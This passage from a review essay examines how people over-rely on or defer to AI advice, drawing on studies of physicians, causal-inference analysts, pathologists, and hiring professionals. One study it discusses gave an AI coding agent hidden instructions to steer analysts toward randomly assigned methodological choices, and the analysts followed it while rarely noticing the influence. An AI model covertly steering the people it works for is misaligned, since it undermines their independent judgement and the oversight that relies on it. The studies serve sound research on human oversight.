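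The decline was also much steeper than a hospital would normally face, and the participants had only the recording and a few facts about the patient. A slower decline would be harder to notice, but physicians who could examine the patient would have better grounds for keeping to their own judgment.

A hospital could still use a record of physicians' first answers even if the physicians overlook the pattern. If physicians are right 75% of the time on their own and the system falls from 90% to 50% accuracy, the share of cases in which they initially disagree with it rises from 30% to 50%. Someone reading a whole department's logs could see that change, but a physician dealing with one patient at a time probably wouldn't. Under an AI-first procedure the rise is much smaller, because the physicians' answers have already moved towards the system's. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that regular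 practice at unaided judgement may keep diagnostic skills from fading, though it takes extra time.

### Doctor first or model first

Judging first helped little with a failing AI, and it may also have a drawback when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who judged cases before seeing the AI's opinion with physicians who saw it first. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases.

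In the AI-first group, 27 physicians read the model's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group worked through each case with conventional resources, recorded their answers and then consulted the model. In both groups, the model then produced a table that set its analysis beside the physician's, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Two physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the final answers.

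| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources (first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders produced higher scores than conventional resources. The 3-point difference between them was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did significantly better on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). After the researchers excluded six people who did not follow the procedure, the AI-first group was also faster, at 631 seconds per case against 723. With those six included, the difference in time was not significant.

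Seeing the model's answer first could raise physicians' scores without improving their thinking. The model alone scored higher than physicians with conventional resources, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model's answers are more persuasive to physicians who have not yet formed their own. The researchers planted no errors and report averages over all the cases, so we cannot tell from their results how either order affected whether physicians accepted the model's mistakes. Judging first did not prevent all harm, since physicians in the AI-second group lowered their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases after consulting the model, though they improved them in 52.

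Everett and colleagues also take one result of the trial as a sign that the model had anchored on the physician's answers, a problem specific to language models. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, but its output contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% of a sample from the AI-first group. The comparison is post hoc and covers 58 cases, and the physicians had different tasks in the two groups, which may account for part of the gap.

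A judge-first procedure can therefore protect the physician's independence while making the model's output depend on her answer. If she writes down a wrong diagnosis and the model repeats it, she will take the repetition for a second opinion and probably become more confident in her error. An institution can avoid this fairly easily by having the model analyse the case before it receives her diagnosis, and showing her the result only after she has committed to a diagnosis.

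### When neither answer is wrong

Diagnoses and heart sounds have right answers, but much expert work involves choosing between defensible options, where an early opinion may be easier to dislodge. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a study of 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and the work took about an hour.

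In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst had to make four choices about method before making a recommendation. These included whether to measure success as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, and whether to assess the programme for the full membership or a narrower set of farms. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to misrepresent the data, and to back down if the data clearly supported the other option.

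Analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of these decisions. If the agent had no influence, the coin flips would have produced a match about half the time. So an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the coin landed in its favour. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement ranged from 81% for the choice of farms to 92% for the measure of success.

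Some analysts had expressed a preference before the agent made its case, which is the closest thing here to a first answer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it argued for the one they preferred. The 6% rate suggests that analysts rarely changed their minds without a push, so the agent's opposition accounts for nearly all of the switching.

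For comparison, people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled gave up their first answer in roughly 29% of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Those were mostly short tasks with a single piece of advice, whereas the analysts worked with an agent that argued for its recommendation while doing the work. The analysts may also have had less reason to resist, since both options were sound.

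Having a preference may still have given some protection. The coin flips should have put the agent on the analyst's side about half the time, so analysts with a preference ended up with the agent's option in roughly 77% of their decisions (the average of 60% in one half and 94% in the other). To produce the overall figure, analysts without a preference must have followed the agent more than 86% of the time. But nobody assigned analysts at random to state a preference. Those who did may have known more about the question, and that knowledge, rather than stating a view, may have made them harder to sway.

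The experiment measures deference, which is how far the agent's preference determined the analyst's choice. Deference would have been just as high if the agent had given excellent advice. None of these figures measures over-reliance, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who hears a good argument for measuring yield per hectare and adopts it has done nothing unreasonable, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* also points out.

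Deference still matters because the institution believes it is getting the expert's judgement. In this experiment, the analysts' choices mostly followed the agent's preference, which was set at random. In ordinary use, a model's preferences are likely to be similar for all its users, so many analysts could settle the same open question the same way without knowing why. The analysts' own accounts would not reveal the agent's influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Mediafax reports that 52% of those who completed the final survey considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

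The influence on the recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts recommended expansion 54% of the time when their agent favoured it and 36% when it favoured the alternative. The main analysis, which also counted a third possible outcome, estimated an effect of 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069), and TecnoAndroid notes that the test was one-sided. By that stage, the analysts could compare a numerical result with a threshold for success, although their earlier choices had helped to produce that result.

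The 86% should not be applied directly to everyday work because, as Obozrevatel points out, the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences to measure their influence. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration calls for extra caution about the borderline effect on the recommendation, but it can hardly explain a gap of 72 points.

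Eleven other analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. The 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak evidence of the agent's effect, but an institution worried about deference cannot assume that removing the agent would help.

### When to hold on to a first answer

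Recording an answer before seeing the recommendation is useful only if the reviewer has some sense of when that answer is right. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a system is right 80% of the time and a physician 75%, with independent errors. If she knows nothing more about a case on which they disagree, she should always side with the system because it is more accurate, so recording her own answer first would be wasted effort.

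Now suppose she feels sure of her answer in half the cases, keeps it in those, and adopts the system's answer in the rest.

| | Her accuracy when sure | Her accuracy when unsure | Accuracy with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her confidence is informative | 95% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Her confidence is uninformative | 75% | 75% | 77.5% |

With the same average accuracy and the same stubbornness, the physician either improves on the system's results by 7.5 points or worsens them by 2.5. Judging first gives her a chance to notice how sure she is before the system's answer affects her confidence, but it cannot make that confidence reliable.

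People do seem to follow a rule like this. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw the AI's answer. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). At that rate, if people with a confidence rating of 2 adopted the AI's answer 60% of the time, those with a rating of 4 would adopt it about a third of the time.

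This may not have protected them. They were right on only 37% of the puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to just under 50%, although they had read that it was right about 76% of the time. Some of them probably kept wrong answers because they felt sure. When people find a task this hard, confidence in a first answer can lead them to keep a mistake as well as a sound judgement.

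By contrast, the first answers of the physicians who listened to heart sounds were worth keeping, but their confidence fell while the AI was getting worse. If confidence affects physicians as it did the puzzle-solvers, this drop would have made them more willing to accept wrong advice when they most needed to reject it. A physician in that position needs to know how often she has been right when she disagreed with the system, which she could not learn from its advertised accuracy of 96%.

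## Questions that ask reviewers to challenge the recommendation

Recording a first answer shows a reviewer whether it differs from the system's recommendation. If the two match, she has little reason to look further, even though both may be wrong. A challenge prompt gives her a reason to do so by asking her to find fault with the recommendation, and it can appear on every case, including those where the two match.

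### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells his doctor about a burning pain in his chest that comes on after dinner. The clinic's language model recommends: "Probable acid reflux. Prescribe an antacid and review in four weeks." The clinic could attach any of these prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Wording | What the doctor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Name the assumptions | What has to be true for this recommendation to be right? | The pain has to come from eating, but he also walks the dog after dinner. |
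| What if | What would happen if the antacid didn't work? | He could go four weeks with untreated heart disease. |
| Reason against | Give one reason why this diagnosis may be wrong. | His father had a heart attack at 55. |
| Devil's advocate | Angina fits these symptoms too, and he smokes. Why not order an ECG today? | She has no good answer. |

The devil's advocate gives the doctor an objection she has to answer, while the other prompts leave her to find one herself. Those prompts can be worded the same way for every patient, so they give no more information about whether a recommendation is right than the fixed disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did. They help a reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if she finds objections to the wrong ones more easily.

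Even a reviewer who objects more often to wrong recommendations than to right ones can raise many false alarms, so an objection is more useful as a reason to check a recommendation than to reject it. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in a task with two possible answers, and the prompt leads her to object seriously to 60% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones. In 100 cases, she objects to 12 wrong recommendations and 16 right ones. If she rejects all 28, she makes 76 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 she would make by accepting everything. If she instead orders a test that gives the right answer in 90% of those 28 cases, she makes about 89 correct decisions.

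### Plans, drafts and planted errors

In July and August 2025, Ghosh and colleagues tested the assumptions and what-if prompts on 214 online participants from Britain and the United States. The participants spent about an hour reviewing five documents that GPT-4o had written. For each, they saw the source material, the model's plan of four to six steps and the resulting draft. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans and made sure that the drafts followed those plans.

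| Task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Notice about library improvements | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | A step emphasised the positive reviews, though many users had complained |
| Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a council meeting | No step covered follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Short brief on a news article | The plan included irrelevant steps |

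Participants rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready, responded to their prompt, gave a second rating and wrote feedback for the AI. The 45 people in the assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and chose the assumptions behind it from a short list or wrote their own. The 50 in the what-if group chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt, and 60 only clicked "Proceed".

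A reviewer can't just accept or reject a long draft as they can a diagnosis, so the researchers measured reliance from the written feedback. They counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as over-reliance and rejecting a sound one as under-reliance.

The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most, a significant difference (*p* = 0.008, Cramér's V = 0.19). Cramér's V measures how strongly two classifications are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If about half of the judgements in these two groups were over-reliant, a V of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of about 19 percentage points. The assumptions group also gave correct feedback more often than the what-if group across all five tasks (V = 0.12, or roughly 12 points).

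However, none of the prompts significantly changed over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy compared with having no prompt. The paper's abstract says the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but over-reliance was significantly lower only in comparison with the what-if prompt. The group with no prompt fell between the two, so the assumptions prompt may have reduced over-reliance slightly, the what-if prompt may have increased it slightly, or both.

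Under-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with no prompt. These differences could be due to chance, but they are mildly reassuring, because a prompt that only made people distrustful should have led them to reject more of the sound drafts. However, one of the two sound drafts was a 45-word library notice, which contained little that even a sceptic could object to.

The assumptions group also changed their readiness ratings more often than people with no prompt (V = 0.12). These changes could go in either direction, so they aren't evidence of better judgement. The gap between the groups was also no longer significant when the researchers allowed for individual differences. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their ratings less often, perhaps because they had considered objections before the prompt appeared.

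### A contradiction in the appendix

The tests behind these comparisons treat every judgement as independent, although each person made several. An appendix describes a statistical model that allows for this, but its figures show the opposite pattern. The model estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, the lowest of the four, and 58% for the what-if group, the highest. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe these figures as consistent with the main results.

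The most likely explanation is that right and wrong judgements were swapped in the model. The model also shows people as more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the main results show that they were less accurate on those. Reversing its figures gives accuracy of 67% with the assumptions prompt, 58% with both prompts, 48% with none and 42% with the what-if prompt, which is the same order as in the main results.

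Even with that correction, the appendix reports two conflicting results on whether the assumptions prompt worked better than no prompt (*p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.33). An institution should want a corrected analysis, or preferably a second experiment, before adopting the prompt based on this experiment.

### Why the assumptions prompt did better

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that looking for assumptions suits the review of a plan because a reviewer can compare the assumptions behind each step with the task. The what-if prompt instead requires her to imagine a change and trace its effects through the later steps. They also interviewed 12 other people who tried both prompts. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. To answer the assumptions prompt, this person went back to the plan and noticed that one step relied on information missing from the source file. Others found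 the what-if prompt tiring or said it interrupted their thinking.

The evidence that the two prompts produced different kinds of thinking is weak. In the main experiment, participants described how the prompts had affected them. The assumptions group more often mentioned testing alternatives, and the what-if group more often mentioned examining the argument. The researchers had intended the reverse, although the difference was not significant.

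A simpler explanation is that the assumptions prompt contained more help. GPT-4o had written separate answer options for every step of every plan, while the what-if prompt used the same template throughout. For the faulty step in the app report, one option was that highlighting positives was most important because it maintained the team's confidence, and the other was that a balanced view would be more persuasive. Anyone who read these had a strong hint that the report was unbalanced. A fairer comparison would ask both groups open-ended questions.

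Neither prompt suited the council summary well, where the error was a missing step. A reviewer may notice an omission while examining the steps a plan contains, but neither prompt asks her to look for one. To catch omissions, it would make more sense to ask what the task requires that the plan doesn't cover.

Answering both prompts had no measurable advantage over answering one. The group that answered both came second on accuracy and did not differ significantly from any other group. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second prompt divides people's attention and adds effort without exposing more errors. Participants did rate the two prompts together as more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt alone. However, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from combining them.

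People who answered both prompts rated them as more helpful than either of the other groups rated theirs, although their accuracy was no better. The two prompts did not differ significantly in rated helpfulness, although the abstract states that people found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt. More interviewees favoured the assumptions prompt. Six of the 12 preferred it overall, compared with four for the what-if prompt, and seven thought it was better for critical thinking, compared with five.

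### Explanations phrased as questions

A system can also phrase its explanation as a question, so that the reader has to judge for herself whether a claim is valid. Suppose someone claims that green tea cures colds because a neighbour drank some and recovered. An ordinary explanation would be that the claim is invalid because one recovery doesn't establish a cause. The question version might be, "If one person recovers after drinking green tea, does it follow that the tea cured him?"

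Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this format with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got no feedback. They also did better than people who saw explanations from a system that was always correct.

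This experiment measured accuracy and compared the questions with explanations. Anyone who accepted every explanation would have made no mistakes, yet some people evidently resisted a correct verdict when the system stated it but reached it themselves when the system only asked questions. The questions therefore seem to have reduced under-reliance. The experiment could not show whether they reduce over-reliance, because the system gave no wrong verdicts.

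If a system misclassifies a statement, the question it generates would probably also focus on the wrong thing, and a leading question may persuade people as easily as a bad explanation. How people judge valid statements also matters, because people who become readier to call any statement flawed will catch more of the flawed ones even if they are no better at telling flawed statements from valid ones.

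MIT Media Lab reports on its project page that the questions also increased people's desire to check information against other sources, though this doesn't show that they would have done so. In its design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*, Microsoft presents the format as a way to promote critical thinking. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with the people who will use the system.

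### Critiques attached to AI suggestions

*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) proposed attaching "provocations" to an AI's suggestions, which are short critiques that point out limitations, risks and possible improvements. They were meant to replace the standard notice that AI can make mistakes with something more specific. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 24 people in *It makes you think*. In a 90-minute session, each person chose either charities to fund or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half of the participants also saw a critique of up to two sentences beside each criterion. For example, one criterion was the amount of money a charity had requested, and the critique was that a larger grant might not achieve more.

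Drosos and colleagues compared the shortlists people produced, recorded what they said as they worked and gave them questionnaires. The experiment did not measure accuracy because there was no correct shortlist. People who saw critiques produced more varied shortlists and commented more on most parts of the AI's suggestions, but these differences were not statistically significant. With 12 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect.

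The comments do show that critiques can make people think. One participant had considered box-office takings important until a critique raised doubts about what they measured. Another, who knew little about charities, had not realised that a new charity might have no track record to assess. But these are selected examples and don't show that people made better decisions.

In the questionnaires, people who saw critiques agreed less strongly than the others that they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.08 against 4.08 on a five-point scale). They also rated the system significantly higher for security. They may have assumed that an AI that criticised its own suggestions had already checked them. The researchers compared dozens of answers, so some differences could be due to chance, but the first difference deserves a larger test because, if real, it would mean that critiques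 can increase over-reliance.

### A devil's advocate in a group

When several people review a recommendation together, those who doubt it may keep quiet if the others agree. A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group favours. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to play this part as a group chooses between applicants. The model has to identify the group's current favourite, select a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. It follows the same instructions even when the group has already chosen the best applicant, so the group has to judge how good the objection is rather than treat it as a sign of an error.

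Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin tested this kind of challenge in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with an AI's recommendation while a language model objected either to the recommendation or to the majority's opinion. The experiment measured how groups relied on the AI and how they felt about the discussion, and found some evidence that objections to the recommendation led to more appropriate reliance, usually without much extra perceived workload.

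It matters whether objections target the AI's advice or the majority's view, because a group may already have rejected the advice. If the group was right to reject it and there are only two options, a model that generates objections to the majority's view produces arguments for the AI's wrong answer.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) draws partly on interviews with people who had junior roles in a group. One felt less isolated when a language model played devil's advocate, because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the challenge was a waste of energy if the group reached the same decision anyway. The paper proposes a hypothetical model in which moderate challenge improves decisions and satisfaction, while too much tires people and makes both worse. The right amount of challenge remains an open question.

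### Considering the opposite

The simplest challenge prompt, which asks for a reason why the output may be wrong, has less support from AI experiments than Ghosh and colleagues suggest. They cite Buçinca and colleagues as having shown that it reduces over-reliance, but none of the designs in that nutrition experiment required participants to explain why a suggestion might be wrong. The better-known evidence for this kind of prompt comes from research that did not involve AI.

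In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Students tended to find the study that supported their view more convincing, even when told to be fair and unbiased. The bias disappeared when they were asked to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

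A physician could similarly ask whether she would find a model's reasoning convincing if it led to a different diagnosis. That question is more specific than telling her to be careful, which may help as little as telling the students to be fair. But the students were correcting for their own strong opinions, and the question may help less when a reviewer accepts a recommendation without much thought.

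Intelligence agencies use more elaborate procedures, called structured analytic techniques, to counter their analysts' biases. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, and marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She then looks for evidence against each explanation and favours the one with the least against it.

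Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. They found mixed evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The method may also have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

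Such a grid can mislead analysts by encouraging them to count contradictions without weighing them. Suppose two reports are each 1.2 times as likely under explanation B as under explanation A, and a third is ten times as likely under A as under B. Two reports count against A and only one against B, so an analyst who only counts them would favour B. If the explanations were equally likely initially and the reports are independent, the evidence favours A by about 7 to 1. A reviewer who lists objections to a recommendation can make the same mistake, because three weak objections look more impressive than one strong argument for it.

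### Does a fixed prompt become a box to tick?

A reviewer who has to answer the same question on every case may soon start typing the same answer. Answering would then take up her time without helping her catch more errors, and the institution's records would make her reviews look more careful than they were.

None of these AI experiments ran long enough to test whether reviewers come to treat the prompts as a formality. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants saw their prompt only five times and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. People in the assumptions group examined more than one step per task on average, although one was enough to continue, so they were not yet treating the prompt as a formality. Participants in Drosos's study each completed only one task, but some already compared the critiques to cookie notices and licence agreements. One was used to ignoring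 "fluff" in warnings and expected to skip any critique that didn't suggest an action. It is also concerning that the analysts left out steps of a method they had been trained to use, although that experiment did not follow them over time either.

However, Drosos and colleagues cite research by Salomon on computer-assisted learning, in which students who periodically had to answer questions such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" showed a lasting improvement in reading comprehension. A repeated question can evidently stay useful when each answer helps the person learn. A reviewer whose system is right 95% of the time is less likely to benefit, because an honest search for faults will usually find nothing serious, and she may learn to expect that.

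*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks. Conversations with an AI reduced their belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it. The study tested conversations rather than a fixed prompt, so it doesn't show whether a prompt becomes less effective over time. But it suggests an institution should not expect reviewers to keep challenging recommendations after it removes the prompt.

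A direct test of whether the prompt becomes a formality would take months but need not be large. Researchers could give 20 reviewers the same prompt for 60 working days, give another 20 no prompt, and plant one error among each reviewer's 20 daily cases. Each group would see 1,200 planted errors. If the prompt was becoming a formality, the prompted group's advantage in catching errors would shrink between the first month and the last. Shorter answers to the prompt would not prove this on their own, because experienced reviewers may find faults faster.

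Drosos and colleagues suggest that critiques would hold people's attention better if they looked like part of the tool rather than warnings. Ghosh and colleagues suggest adapting prompts to the task and to how each person thinks. Neither team tested its suggestion.

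## Time pressure, incentives and institutional rules

Answering a challenge prompt five times in an hour during an experiment is very different from answering it every day for a year. Participants in the experiments usually reviewed a few dozen cases at most and might earn a bonus for good answers. The advice they saw was often wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. A radiologist who reads mammograms for a living has a long list to finish, and most of her software's suggestions are right. If she misses a tumour, she may not find out for months, or ever.

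A reader may also share responsibility with a second reader. If one reader catches 75% of the software's errors, two independent readers would together catch about 94%. But if each is less careful because the other is there, and so catches only 50%, the pair catches 75%, the same as one careful reader.

Spatola argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that productivity targets and lack of time turn review into routine acceptance. He reports that in his own research, help that supplied direct answers was associated with growing reliance. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

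### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. On this account, over-reliance is a choice that designers and employers can influence. A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

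*q* × *s* × *B* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *s* is the chance that a check would correct it, *B* is the benefit of avoiding the mistake and *C* is the cost of the check.

Suppose checking a recommendation takes three minutes and corrects half of the wrong ones. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's study, a reviewer corrects one error for every 20 minutes of checking. If 5% are wrong, each corrected error takes two hours. The reviewer spends the time but most of the benefit goes to the patient, so she may prefer to skip the check even when the hospital would be better off if she did it.

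Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's proposed path, highlighted on the maze or written as a list of turns. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the main task.

| Change | Over-reliance |
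|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of an easy one, suggestion only | Rose |
| Highlighted path added, easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added, hard maze | Fell |
| Written path instead of a highlighted one, medium or hard maze | Rose |
| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01, hard maze | Fell |

These results fit the account well. The highlighted path helped when solving the maze alone took much more work than following a line, and it also raised accuracy on the hard mazes. People also valued the easier check, giving up about 19 more credits out of 100 in the last experiment to see a highlighted path than to see a written one.

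Making the check easier seems to have had a larger effect than raising the reward. In the bonus experiment, the estimated effect of the highlighted path was 2.47 in the paper's statistical models, compared with 0.93 for the fifty-fold increase in the bonus. The researchers tested the bonus for its effect on over-reliance, so it is unclear whether the bonus also led people to reject more correct suggestions.

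Few real explanations are as easy to check as these, because the AI's path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong, and anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed the wall. Over-reliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw that version, but a system that could mark its own errors this reliably wouldn't need a reviewer to find them.

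### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Under a deadline, time spent checking one case is no longer available for the next. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a deadline on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test.

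The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI, which was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

Average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. The researchers also counted how often experts put a sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then moved it to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, which they report as a 7% automation bias rate.

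The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with over-reliance rates in other experiments. It could also include changes the AI did not cause. Experts often give different estimates for the same image on different days, and the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

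The AI also led experts to correct their judgement of whether a sample had enough tumour cells, but only 29 times. So although their estimates became more accurate on average, switching towards the AI did slightly more harm than good to this judgement.

Harmful switches were no more common with the countdown than without it (19 in each case). The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the countdown made people rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017).

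That extra reliance may have been reasonable, because the experts were less accurate alone when they had to hurry and so had more to gain from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that clinical time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, and a countdown on ten images can't reproduce the effect of a long shift.

### Ten cents for a right answer

Higher stakes should have the opposite effect from a deadline. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in the 2026 preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

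In three of the experiments, some people earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second of these, which had 843 people, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question. The table gives the results of that experiment.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI available, no stakes | AI available, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
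| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Times people asked the AI, out of six | n/a | n/a | 5.27 | 4.53 |

With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Anyone could have declined every question and lost nothing. If the percentages cover all six questions, people with both AI and stakes lost about 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without AI.

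The pattern was similar in another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. Stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% when people saw the AI's answer and made no difference when they did not. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its figures are clear.)

The AI was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But people had to decide based on how reliable they expected the AI to be. Under these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who knew that AI systems answer most film questions correctly, but did not know that they fail on small visual details, had a good reason to use the AI's answer.

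Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments also cannot show whether the stakes made people more discerning or only more distrustful.

Employers seldom pay per answer, but they can hold people responsible for their decisions, as Dratsch proposed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability for accuracy reduced over-reliance and errors of commission. What people are accountable for probably matters, because a clerk who has to justify every rejection but no acceptance has a reason to accept.

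### Civil servants, recruiters and lenders

Officials may also follow advice selectively, when it suits what they already believe. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whatever its source. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

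The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for the same officials once the memory fades.

Institutions often count on reviewers to stop an algorithm from discriminating. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions by people, by AI and by the two together. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test here, recruiting 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

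Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

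The professionals followed both systems to the same limited degree. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by always following either system.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, those using the fair system showed no gender preference, and those using the generic system favoured men. The generic system also produced discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

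These reviewers under-relied on the systems, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion, and still let discrimination through. A low rate of agreement with a system is therefore not evidence of good oversight. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

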